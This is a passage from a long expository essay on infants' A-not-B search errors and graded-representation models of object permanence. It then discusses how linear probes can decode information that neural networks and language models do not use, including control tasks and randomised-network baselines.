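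If the infant remembers its reaches partly as movements of its body, a change in its body between the A and B trials should make it less likely to reach to A by mistake. In an experiment that Smith and colleagues published in 1999, infants sat for the A trials and stood for the B trials, and made far fewer errors. Researchers in the same group reported a similar improvement when infants wore wrist weights for only one of the two kinds of trial. Standing up gives an infant no information about where the toy is, so a theory about its concept of objects doesn't predict this improvement. Diamond's theory could accommodate it if the habit depends on the posture in which the infant acquired it.

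Wrist weights also help older children in a different task, but probably for another reason. Arterberry, Hespos and Herth (2017), in *Integration of Thought and Action*, tested 35 two-year-olds on a search task in which an object moves out of sight to its final place. Children wearing weighted wrist bands searched more accurately. An earlier study had found the same at 29 months. The children wore the bands throughout the task, so the weights didn't make one reach feel different from the last. The weights may have slowed the children down and given them time to resist their first impulse. That would fit Diamond's theory better than one based on a mismatch between remembered and present movements.

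The field theory also predicts that very young infants will avoid the error that older infants make. They reach so unsteadily that no two reaches are much alike, so they shouldn't build up a strong memory of reaching to A. Clearfield, Diedrich and colleagues (2006), in *Young infants reach correctly in A-not-B tasks*, tested 14 infants every month from 5 to 8 months. Infants that young don't search for hidden toys, so the experimenter used two visible objects, waved one of them, and let the infant reach after 3 seconds. On the switch to B, 15% reached to A at 5 months and 85% did at 8 months. The most common pattern at 5 months was to reach correctly throughout. In two other infants, whose arm movements the researchers tracked through the first year, the error appeared when their reaches became straighter and steadier.

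This result supports the theory, because most rival theories would predict fewer errors with age, not more. But as Clearfield and colleagues acknowledge, Munakata's 1998 model makes the same prediction using memories of what the infant has seen instead of memories of movement. So the experiment supports the idea that a slowly built memory competes with a short-lived one, but it doesn't show that the slowly built memory is of movement.

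Diamond replied that Thelen and colleagues had studied a different task. Their two lids were the same brown as the box and less than half the usual distance apart. They gave infants four training trials and six more at A, whereas most experimenters give one or two there. Usually they hid no toy, so an infant had little reason to prefer one lid to the other. Clearfield and colleagues cite studies in which infants erred at the same rate with and without a hidden toy. That weakens Diamond's objection, although infants could err equally often for different reasons. The infants who erred after only watching are at least as great a problem for the field theory as for Diamond's, because they had no reaches to A to remember.

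Diamond also argued that the field theory contains the two parts of her own, working memory and inhibition. The infant must remember the target during the reach and inhibit a lingering memory of the previous movement. Apart from the effects of posture, the theories predict much the same behaviour. The bigger difference is that Thelen and colleagues don't think the infant has knowledge that the reach fails to express. Yet in their equation, activation at B persists after the infant sees the toy go there, and it carries information about where the toy went. In *An embodied theory in search of a body*, Munakata, Sahni and Yerys (2001) question how far the model is really a theory of the body.

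### Does the adult mislead the infant?

In an ordinary A-not-B task, an adult looks at the infant, smiles and talks to it while hiding a toy at A several times. József Topál and colleagues suggested in 2008 that the infant takes these signals as a lesson that A is the place to look for toys. In their experiment, 81% of infants made the error with the usual signals, 48% when the experimenter sat sideways and did not communicate with them, and 41% when a curtain hid the experimenter entirely.

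The drop is large, but guessing would also produce an error rate near 50%. An adult who suddenly stops communicating may distract or upset an infant enough to make it search at random. In the experiment described earlier, Dunn and Bremner therefore kept the adult's behaviour close to normal and changed only where the adult looked once the toy was at B. Each of the three groups had 16 infants. They also counted each infant's errors before it found the toy at B, because an infant who is guessing should find the toy sooner than one who is convinced it is at A.

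On the first B trial, 13 of the 16 infants searched wrongly when the experimenter looked straight ahead, and 10 of 16 when the experimenter looked at B. A difference of three infants could easily be chance. The difference was clearer over repeated trials, where infants made an average of 2.75 errors before succeeding when the experimenter looked straight ahead, but 1.31 when the experimenter looked at B. When the experimenter looked at A, the average was 3.0, only slightly higher than for looking straight ahead, perhaps because most infants were already making the error.

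Infants clearly pay attention to the adult, but this gives only limited support to Topál's theory. The adult's gaze may have drawn their attention to B, which would help them under almost any theory. Most infants also searched in the wrong place the first time even when the adult was looking at the right one, so misleading signals are unlikely to be the only cause. Dunn and Bremner prefer the dynamic field theory, in which an adult's gaze can be one of several inputs.

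### Does the infant know where the toy is?

The 7-month-olds in the button experiments had the skill to retrieve the toy but didn't use it. They are the main evidence against the view that infants know where the toy is all along and lack only the skill to retrieve it. If that view is correct, infants' failures are not evidence about object permanence.

Diamond argues that an infant who reaches to A sometimes knows that the toy is at B, and complains that Thelen and colleagues left out the word "sometimes" when they quoted this claim. Diamond compares the infant to someone phoning a friend whose number has changed. The caller may dial the old number because they have forgotten the new one, or out of habit while reminding themselves of the new one. Infants usually look where they reach, and Diamond says they rarely show clear surprise at finding A empty. Many A-not-B errors may therefore be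 due to forgetting, and only the others would show a gap between competence and performance.

According to dynamic field theory, no single answer holds across every task. An infant may be more inclined towards B when it watches and towards A when it reaches, because only reaching brings in the memory of earlier reaches. Looking longer when someone retrieves the toy from A would then be another behaviour, and no better evidence than reaching of what the infant knows. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What You Think it is*, go further and argue that psychologists can explain behaviour by the resources of brain, body and surroundings that a task calls on, instead of by internally represented knowledge. This explains why changes to the task matter so much, but makes it harder to say what an infant carries over from one task to the next.

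Topál's theory allows two explanations. The infant may represent the toy at B correctly but search at A because the adult seems to have shown it that it should search there. Or it may have learned that toys are found at A and expect the toy to be there, in which case it doesn't know where the toy is. Dunn and Bremner's finding that infants seem to expect the toy wherever they have just searched fits the second explanation better.

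## Can one internal representation guide looking but not reaching?

Infants who had learned to push a button to get a toy pushed it about as often when an opaque screen hid no toy as when it hid one, so a lack of skill doesn't explain the result. Munakata and colleagues proposed that an infant's representation of a hidden toy might be strong enough to make the infant look longer at an odd event but too weak to guide reaching. To show how this could happen, they trained a small neural network in which one set of internal units feeds two outputs, one for looking and one for reaching. Researchers can record every activation in such a network, which they can't do in an infant.

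### Strong and weak representations

A graded representation is an internal state that can be weaker or stronger. As Munakata and McClelland explain in *Connectionist models of development* (2003), a pattern of activity can vary in how many units contribute to it, how active they are and how much noise it contains.

The rival view is that infants have a principle, such as "objects persist when hidden", but something else stops them from acting on it. Munakata and colleagues reply that behaviour can fit a principle even if nothing in the infant uses it, just as planets move in accordance with Kepler's laws without calculating their positions from them.

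They also point to people with brain damage who succeed on one test of perception and fail on another. Some patients can judge whether two objects are the same or different but have trouble identifying them. Some people who can no longer recognise faces learn the correct name for a face they once knew faster than they learn a wrong name. Martha Farah and colleagues attributed both patterns to a single damaged system whose weak representations are good enough only for the easier task. These cases make a graded explanation plausible, although a damaged adult brain may not work like a developing one.

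### A network that predicts a hidden ball

The network has 14 input units in two rows of seven. One row represents the possible positions of a ball, and the other represents the possible positions of a barrier in front of it. The barrier moves one position at a time. When it covers the ball, the ball's input unit switches off. The barrier moves one step further, may wait there for up to four more steps, and then moves back. It covers the ball for three to seven steps in total. At every step, the network has to predict the next input.

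In other sequences there is only a barrier, only a ball, or nothing. While the barrier is over the ball's position, the input is the same whether or not there is a ball behind it. To predict correctly, the network therefore needs a trace of what it received earlier. It is a recurrent network, which means that its 15 internal units, or hidden units, receive a record of their own past activations along with the current input. Leaving out constant terms, the equations are:

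h(t) = σ(W·x(t) + R·c(t − 1))

c(t) = 0.5·c(t − 1) + 0.5·h(t)

y(t) = σ(P·h(t))

Here x(t) is the input at step t, h(t) is the list of hidden activations, c(t) is the running record of them, and y(t) is the prediction of the next input. W, R and P are tables of weights, and σ is the logistic function. After each step, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error between the prediction and the next input.

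The running record can't preserve a trace of the ball for long by itself. If the hidden units stopped responding to the ball once the barrier covered it, the difference the ball had made to c would halve at every step, leaving one eighth after three steps and 1/128 after seven. For the trace to last, the recurrent weights in R have to recreate it at each step, and they get better at this with training.

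Munakata and colleagues measured the network's sensitivity to the hidden ball just before it should reappear:

sensitivity = predicted ball activation when there was a ball − predicted ball activation when there was none

Suppose the network predicts 0.75 when there was a ball and 0.20 when there wasn't (these numbers are invented). Its sensitivity is the difference, 0.55. Taking the difference matters because a high prediction might only be a guess. Half of the sequences with a barrier include a ball, so a network that remembered which way the barrier was moving, but not whether there had been a ball, would minimize its squared error by predicting 0.5 at this point in every sequence. Its sensitivity would be zero.

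Sensitivity rose gradually over 1,000 epochs, or rounds, of training, and at every stage it was higher for shorter delays. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times from different random weights and found the same general pattern. This pattern resembles Diamond's finding that infants can tolerate longer delays as they get older. Only the shape of the results can be compared, because a step in the simulation has no fixed length in seconds.

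If the network predicts a ball and none appears, its prediction error is large. The researchers treat this error as the signal that makes an infant look longer at an impossible event.

### Finding the trace of the ball

The hidden units also carry information about the barrier, such as which way it is moving. To isolate the ball's contribution, the researchers recorded the 15 activations at one step of a sequence with a ball and a barrier, then subtracted the activations at the same step of the matching sequence with only a barrier. For a ball in plain view, they subtracted the activations for an empty display from those for a ball alone.

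Five of the 15 units responded most strongly to a visible ball. After 100 epochs, these units kept only a weak trace of the ball once the barrier covered it. By 1,000 epochs, the pattern for a hidden ball was much more like the pattern for a visible one, most clearly in four of those five units.

The researchers measured the likeness by multiplying each unit's difference for the hidden ball by its difference for the visible ball and adding up the 15 products. This total, the dot product, grew with training and fell with each step that the ball stayed covered. A dot product can fall because a pattern has become fainter or because it has changed into a different pattern, and only the first is a weaker representation in the intended sense. The unit-by-unit comparison suggests that the hidden ball's pattern was largely a fainter version of the visible ball's.

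The simulation also shows that the network uses the trace, which a probe alone could not establish. The input is the same whether or not a ball is hidden, so any difference in the prediction must come from the hidden units' record of earlier inputs.

### One trace, two outputs

The researchers then added a second output that received input from the same hidden units. Like the first, it learned to predict where things would be next, but its training began later and its learning rate was a tenth as high (0.0025 instead of 0.025). For a time, the first output responded to both visible and hidden balls, while the second responded almost only to visible ones. The 7-month-olds in the button experiments showed the same pattern, assuming their looking behaviour was like that of other infants their age.

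A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a less developed output needs a stronger trace. Suppose the trace has a strength of 1 for a visible ball, 0.25 for a hidden one and 0 for no ball. Each output computes σ(w × trace − 1), where the weight w is 6 for the first output and 2 for the second. Without a ball, both give σ(−1), or 0.27.

| | Sensitivity to a visible ball | Sensitivity to a hidden ball |
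|---|---|---|
| First output (w = 6) | 0.99 − 0.27 = 0.72 | 0.62 − 0.27 = 0.35 |
| Second output (w = 2) | 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 | 0.38 − 0.27 = 0.11 |

The second output works fairly well when the trace is strong, so a researcher who tested it only with visible balls might conclude that it worked normally. When the ball is hidden, the trace is too weak to make up for the small weight, and the output produces almost no response.

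### Freezing half of the network

Either a stronger trace or a better output could close the gap. To separate the two, Munakata and colleagues waited until the second output's sensitivity to a hidden ball first reached 0.2 at the shortest delay, which happened at epoch 360 in their example run. They then froze one set of weights and kept training the rest.

When they froze the weights leading to the second output, its sensitivity to hidden balls still rose to about the same level as in a normal network, so the improvement came entirely from the stronger trace. When they instead froze the weights that formed and maintained the trace, the second output improved but remained much worse at long delays than at short ones. Results were similar across 20 runs, although the final level of performance varied.

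The example above works the same way. If the hidden ball's trace strengthens from 0.25 to 0.8 and the second output's weight stays at 2, that output's sensitivity rises from 0.11 to 0.38. If the trace stays at 0.25 and the weight rises to 6 instead, the sensitivity is 0.35. But after a longer delay, when the trace might have faded to 0.1, the same weight gives only 0.13.

Only the first output's errors strengthened the trace, because the researchers didn't let the second output's errors affect the hidden units. If infants work in a similar way, watching objects disappear and reappear could improve their reaching even if they don't practice reaching. However, the second output already responded slightly to hidden balls when the freezing began, so the experiment shows that a stronger trace can make a weak connection effective, but not whether it can create a new one.

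### What would a probe find?

Munakata and colleagues didn't train a probe on the network, but we can infer what one would show. The first output applies the logistic function to a weighted sum of the hidden activations, as a linear probe does. If the first output can distinguish a hidden ball from no ball, a well-fitted linear probe should be able to do so too, even at a stage when the second output hardly responds to the ball. The probe's result would be the same whichever output was using the information.

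The information about the hidden ball is decodable, and the looking output uses it, but the reaching output barely does. The information is still usable for reaching, because the connections already exist and a stronger trace is enough to make them work.

The second output is much like a probe, since it learns to read the hidden units without changing them. But researchers train a probe until it does as well as it can, whereas this output started learning late and learned slowly. Whether a probe or an output can extract information therefore depends on its training as well as on the information.

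For the same reason, a probe's accuracy would be a poor measure of the trace's strength. The network contains no random noise, so a probe with large enough weights could detect a very faint trace. The probe would also have few states to classify. Across all the delays, the hidden units have only 22 distinct states while the barrier is over the ball's position, 11 with a ball and 11 without. A linear probe with 15 weights and a constant could probably fit many random labellings of 22 states, so its success would mean little unless it also worked on delays left out of the fitting.

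### How much does the simulation explain?

The researchers built the second output's delay into the simulation. They suggest that reaching might need a stronger representation because it is more complex, takes more effort, happens less often or develops later. Infants look at interesting things from birth but don't reach consistently until 3 or 4 months old. The second output doesn't control an arm, and the simulation can't show which of these reasons, if any, is correct. It shows that one representation could produce the infants' pattern of success and failure, but not that it does. The freezing result is more informative because the built-in delay didn't guarantee that a stronger trace alone would overcome it.

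Someone who believes that infants have a principle of object permanence could also describe the weak trace as poor memory that keeps an intact competence from showing. Munakata and colleagues accept that an account based on memory, attention or general capacity might fit the results, but they object that such accounts rarely explain how the missing capacity develops. In the network, the same weight changes that first make it sensitive to hidden balls later make it sensitive over longer delays, so there is no separate principle for better memory to reveal.

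A more serious challenge is whether the network can handle new situations. The researchers trained another version with 30 objects and tested it with 5 new ones. In ten runs, it tracked the new objects almost as well as the familiar ones. But each object was a different combination of three active units out of seven, so every new object shared units with familiar ones. The psychologist Gary Marcus showed that the networks failed in other, only slightly different situations, such as when the barrier came from the right instead of the left or the hidden object was in a different place.

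*Can connectionism save constructivism?* (Marcus, 1998) argues that models like this fail to generalise as people do and presuppose some of the representations they are supposed to learn. The second criticism partly applies here, because the input already separates the ball from the barrier. Munakata and colleagues call this a simplification and don't assume that infants are born with the same information. They reply to the first criticism that infants have much more varied experience than the network, and that animals with a restricted upbringing also respond poorly to new things. For example, animals that have seen only horizontal lines behave as if blind to vertical ones. Munakata and colleagues expect networks with more structure and richer training to do better, but these simulations don't test that.

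### Familiar and new toys in the dark

If experience with an object strengthens an infant's representation of it, the infant should keep track of that object more easily when it is hidden. Shinskey and Munakata tested this prediction in *Familiarity Breeds Searching*. They let 24 seven-month-olds reach repeatedly for a clay object until the infants lost interest in it. They then presented either that object or a new one, sometimes in the light and sometimes just before turning the lights off. Parents held the infants' hands until one second after the lights went out, so that no reach in the dark had begun in the light.

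In the light, infants reached for a new object on 88% of trials and for the familiar one on 39%. In the dark, the preference reversed, and they reached for a new object on 20% of trials and for the familiar one on 32%. Of the 24 infants, 13 reached more often for the familiar object in the dark, 3 reached more often for new ones and 8 showed no preference. Seven of those 8 didn't reach in the dark at all.

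The reversal is good evidence that infants in the dark weren't just reaching for whatever they found most interesting. It also fits the idea of graded representations, because infants had the most experience with the familiar object yet wanted it less when they could see it. But Shinskey and Munakata acknowledge other explanations. Infants might understand that all hidden objects persist but remember new ones less well, or a new object might take up mental resources they need for reaching.

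The result also supports the 1997 simulation only loosely. That network handled new objects almost as well as familiar ones, so the prediction of a clear advantage for familiar objects comes from the general idea of graded representations rather than from the network's results.

### Active and latent memories

In *Infant perseveration and implications for object permanence theories* (1998), Munakata proposed that the A-not-B error results from competition between active and latent memory traces. In this model, an active trace is activity that continues after the toy disappears, and a latent trace is a change in the connections between units, left by earlier events, that affects how the network responds later. Earlier trials leave latent traces that favour A. When the toy is hidden at B, these compete with the active trace for B, and the infant reaches to A if the active trace is too weak.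 A weak trace for B alone could explain why an infant guesses, but not why it goes back to A.

The model also offers a different explanation for why infants sometimes look at the right place while reaching for the wrong one. Infants look at the hiding places more often than they reach for them, so the looking system has more chances to update. Diamond called this idea new and promising.

Diamond had several objections to the rest. The active trace seemed to be the same thing as working memory, and it was unclear whether a latent trace made the memory of B fade faster or only took over once that memory had faded. Neither the model nor Diamond's own theory easily explains why a few extra trials at A don't make the error more likely. The model also begins with four practice trials at A, while most laboratories give none. Munakata had reported that infants do better with many hiding places than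 with two, but Diamond found that this advantage disappeared when the experimenter covered all the places at once, as is usual with two. Diamond also couldn't see how a fading memory of B would explain errors made with the toy in view.

Munakata replied in *Infant perseveration* (1998) that existing studies had resolved some of the disagreements about data, but did not claim that the theoretical ones were settled. The objections weaken the model as a full explanation of the A-not-B error. They matter less for the 1997 simulation, which has only one hiding place and tests whether the network keeps track of the ball at all.

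Latent traces also suggest another reason an infant might succeed at a looking task but fail at a reaching task. Munakata and colleagues point out that nothing in view reminds an infant of a hidden toy when it has to reach, so it may need an active trace. In a looking task, the infant sees the outcome, and a latent trace may be enough to affect its response. A probe trained on activations during the delay could miss a latent trace, because the trace would be stored in the connections. The trace would then affect the infant's behaviour even though the probe couldn't decode it, which is the reverse of an unused feature.

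### Weak signals or separate ones?

An infant may fail to reach for the toy because of trouble combining its trace of the toy with other information, rather than because the trace is too weak. Mareschal, Plunkett and Harris (1995), in *Developing Object Permanence*, built a network with separate modules for what an object is and where it is going. A third module combines the two to produce a reach. Following an object with the eyes requires only its position, but reaching also depends on what the object is, because infants don't reach for everything. The researchers trained the third module to reach for two of four objects and ignore the other two.

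The network quickly learned both to track a visible object and to reach for it. When the object it was supposed to reach for was hidden, tracking improved faster than reaching. The gap opened after about 5,000 presentations, was still clear at around 20,000 and disappeared with further training. It arose even though both outputs received the same information about position from the same hidden units.

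Mareschal and colleagues tested whether the need to combine information caused the delay by using hidden objects that the network was supposed to ignore. The network can reject these by their features alone, whatever their position, and it learned to do so faster than it learned to track them. This supports their explanation, but the network may also have learned faster because the correct response to an unwanted object is always the same, with every output unit at zero. This is much easier to learn than a response that depends on where the object is.

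Mareschal and colleagues accepted graded representations. In the 1995 paper, they held that hidden objects need stronger representations than visible ones and that reaching also requires combining information. In *A computational and neuropsychological account of object-oriented behaviours in infancy* (1999), they attributed the delay in reaching to this second requirement. They also predicted that young infants would differ in how well they could use a hidden object's colour and position, and reported that evidence had since supported this.

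Munakata and colleagues object that infants' looking times depend on more than a hidden object's position. Infants also respond to its height, for example. The researchers think integration may explain why infants track hidden objects before they reach for them, but not why infants look longer at impossible events so early.

A probe for position could succeed in either model, so it wouldn't show which one was right. A better test would be to strengthen the trace of the object's position without further training the reaching output. In the 1997 network, this was enough to produce a response to hidden balls. If the problem is integration, strengthening the trace should help much less until the system has also learned to combine position with identity. Looking and reaching may also rely on separate representations in different visual pathways of the brain, in which case strengthening the one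 used for looking might not help reaching at all. Munakata and colleagues considered this possibility and said they had no evidence favouring their own model over it.

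## How can a network carry information that it does not use?

In Munakata and colleagues' network, the looking output used the trace of the hidden ball, but the reaching output barely did. A network can also carry information that affects none of its outputs. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, and it usually doesn't penalise a network for keeping information that they don't depend on.

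### A network with two hidden units

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is +1 or −1 independently of the other. Two hidden units copy them, so h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. The output is:

y = sign(1·h₁ + 0·h₂)

A probe with a weight of 0 on h₁ and 1 on h₂ reads x₂ correctly every time. But changing h₂ never changes y, because the network multiplies h₂ by zero. So x₂ is decodable but unused, as anyone can confirm by checking all four possible inputs.

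Now suppose the second weight is 0.1 instead of 0.

| h₁ | h₂ | Score (h₁ + 0.1·h₂) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.9 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.9 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.1 | −1 |

Changing h₂ moves the score by 0.2, but the answer always follows h₁. A researcher would conclude that the network uses x₂ if they recorded scores, but not if they recorded only answers. The change in score can matter in practice when answers are chosen at random with probabilities that depend on the score, as language models often do when choosing words. If the network answered +1 with probability σ(score), changing h₂ from +1 to −1 when h₁ is +1 would lower that probability from 0.75 to 0.71, and would occasionally change the answer.

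Finally, suppose the second weight is 0 again and the two inputs agree 90% of the time. A probe that sees only h₁ can now predict x₂ with 90% accuracy by guessing that the inputs are equal. The first unit doesn't encode x₂ separately, since its activation is the same whether or not x₂ agrees with x₁. Testing the probe on new examples wouldn't reveal this if the inputs still agreed 90% of the time, but testing it only on examples where they disagree would, because the probe would get every one wrong. The probe in *Beyond Decodability* that predicts grammatical category from particular words is a realistic case of the same problem.

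### Information passed along from the input

The second hidden unit carries x₂ only because it copies the input. Large networks also preserve much of their input. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that, with probability one, a standard language model gives every prompt a different final list of activations. The activations depend smoothly on the weights, so two prompts can produce identical activations only at exceptional settings of the weights, which random starting weights have zero probability of hitting and ordinary training doesn't reach. In billions of comparisons across six models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same activations.

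They also built an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at every position. It tries each possible first token (a word or piece of a word) until one reproduces the first list of activations, then does the same for the second token, and so on.

It follows that any property determined by the text, such as its language or how many times it contains the letter "e", can in principle be recovered from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. But a linear probe may not be able to find it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that although the activations determine the text, computing the text from them efficiently is difficult.

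A linear probe can easily decode some properties from a network even before training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on artificial images. Some showed a coloured, textured shape, and others showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. When AlexNet's weights were random, a linear probe on its last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly. On the letter images, the probe identified both the large and the small letters with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

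Language models show the same effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon that was shown photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper recommends running each probe on randomised copies of a network as well as on the trained one. For BERT, an early language model, probes at every layer judged whether film reviews were positive or negative better than chance. None did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies, although the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. The test used only 1,000 sentences, so it might have missed a modest effect of training.

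Another experiment in the paper revisited evidence that language models represent geography. It used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the word embeddings alone, which are the lists of numbers that represent words at the input. After the names passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38%, while the trained layers slightly improved on the 45%. Most of what the probe found was therefore already in the embeddings. The amount that training added is better evidence about what the later layers compute than the probe's total score.

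### Information learned for another task

Word embeddings are themselves the product of training, and Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed how much difference this makes in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For some networks, they used only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the decision. They then trained a probe to tell past from present in other sentences. For one network design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of pairs of mixed tense, where guessing would give 50%. The probe's accuracy therefore didn't show whether tense could have helped with the task.

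The researchers then trained networks on the full set of sentence pairs, starting some from ready-made embeddings and others from random ones. The probe's accuracy dropped from 82.5% with the ready-made embeddings to 61.4% with the random ones, so most of the information about tense had come from whatever task originally produced the embeddings. The networks that started from random embeddings still carried some of it, and again it made little difference whether they had trained on sentences of mixed tense.

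Ravichander and colleagues called this incidental encoding and left its causes to future work. They tested network designs older than the transformer, which current language models use. Later research has identified some of the causes in transformers.

### Information for another position

A transformer computes a list of activations at every token and uses it to predict the next one. Through a mechanism called attention, later positions can also draw on that list. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, investigated why such models learn features that don't help predict the next token. They divided the gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust the weights, into parts that add up exactly:

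total gradient = direct + pre-cached + shared

The direct part comes from predicting the next token from the activations at a given position. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that draw on those activations through attention. The shared part comes from computations that bypass the position. The shared part still affects the activations there because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature useful at one position tends to appear at others.

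The researchers applied this to a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. Probes decoded the contents of these squares less accurately than those of the relevant squares, but better than chance. The direct part had no detectable effect on how the model learned to represent the irrelevant squares. The pre-cached and shared parts both had positive effects, and the shared part's effect was probably larger.

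A pre-cached feature counts as used because the network uses it at a later position, but a shared feature may have no use at the position where the probe finds it.

Sharing might also explain a result in Huang and Chang (2025), *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained an image transformer to count objects. It divides an image into patches and gives its answer from a separate summary token. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from a single patch containing an object. Yet replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count no longer changed the answer. The weights that process the summary token also process the patches, so the patches may contain the count as a by-product. Huang and Chang suggest only that the answer is already fixed in the summary token by then.

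It is harder to say how much language models prepare information for later words. In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) contrasted such preparation, called pre-caching, with a "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, on which the features that best predict the next word also happen to help with later ones. They found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small language model, but more in larger models. In Gemma 2, a newer model, Rofin and colleagues found that the features with the most influence on later predictions contributed less than others to a linear predictor of upcoming tokens, which supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Reading a future word from the current activations with a probe therefore does not show that the model stored that word for later.

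The information a network carries also depends on the task it was trained on. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained to find paths carried considerable information about later steps. In models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, this information declined steadily the further ahead the step was.

### What training keeps and what it suppresses

Networks can encode information that is irrelevant to their task. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of the letters "a" and "b" began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" somewhere after the first letter in half the strings, chosen at random. The "c" didn't affect the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. When they reduced the network from 600 hidden units to as few as 10, it solved the task equally well but the probe's accuracy fell, so networks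 with spare capacity may keep more information they don't need.

Training removes some of the information that a network does not use. When Hermann and Lampinen trained image networks to classify one property, such as shape, that property became easier to decode. The others became harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance. When two properties each predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training. They favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. The other property sometimes became harder to decode than in the untrained network.

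A further experiment compared an easy feature with a hard one. A linear layer could extract the easy feature from the input, but the hard one depended on how several inputs combined. The hard feature matched the correct label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. Once the easy feature matched 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the easy feature was less reliable. A probe could read the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for the task, but could read the hard feature reliably only when other tests showed that the network was relying on it.

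This suggests that a probe's success is better evidence of use when the feature takes substantial computation. A network can get an easy feature from its input with little computation, but it learns to compute a hard one only if that helps with some prediction. The Othello results show, however, that the prediction may be at a different position from the one the researcher probes.

A feature's strength in the activations is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to output both an easy and a hard feature without error. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the hard one for about 5%, although the network needed both equally. Similarly, shrinking a hidden unit's activation to a tenth of its size and multiplying its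 outgoing weight by ten would leave the output unchanged.

### When the probe does the learning

A probe can also succeed because it has learned the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, applied their random-label control to probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. In this control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as:

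selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained the probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, with these results:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but could memorise far more of the random labels, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). One explanation is that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which helps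 a probe that memorises.

Later researchers questioned what the control measures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that real words can have more than one part of speech. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task, so pure memorisation works there in a way that it doesn't for real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a misleading result from the control. Its new kind of probe scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it look less selective than the alternatives, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The control score also depends on the activations, because a probe can memorise labels more easily when it can easily identify each word from them.

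*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the correct labels given the activations. On this measure, a probe that reaches high accuracy only by memorising a lot scores worse than one that finds a simple pattern.

Researchers still use control tasks, but may design them to test for a specific shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from language models' written reasoning. The probes predicted whether transplanting those activations would let the model answer correctly without the reasoning. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from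 the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they were detecting more than position.

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, so it doesn't replace a test on a randomised network, which measures how much the probe can read from a network that hasn't been trained. Neither shows whether the trained network uses the information. Researchers test that by changing the network's activations.

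### Can a probe find probabilities that the network never computed?

A probe can even recover the result of a calculation that the network may not have carried out. A Bayesian posterior gives the probability of each possible value of an unknown quantity in light of the evidence. Suppose two measurements put an object at 10 and 14, with normally distributed errors whose variances are 1 and 3, and nothing else is known about its position. The best estimate gives more weight to the more reliable measurement:

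(10/1 + 14/3) / (1/1 + 1/3) = 11

The posterior is centred on 11 and has a variance of 1 / (1/1 + 1/3) = 0.75. A network trained to output only the best estimate has to take reliability into account, but it does not have to output the variance.

Orhan and Ma (2016), in *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, trained networks on tasks of this kind. They froze a trained network's hidden layer and connected it to a larger network that received a third measurement. To weight the third measurement properly, the larger network needed information about the uncertainty of the estimate from the first two. It performed well, so they concluded that the hidden layer had largely preserved this information.

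Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, pointed out that a "copycat" network, whose hidden layer only copies its inputs, passes the same test. The inputs contain everything needed to work out the posterior, so a readout connected to the hidden layer can do the calculation itself. Kalburge and Lengyel use the term "readout fallacy" for inferring from such a test that the hidden layer does Bayesian computation.

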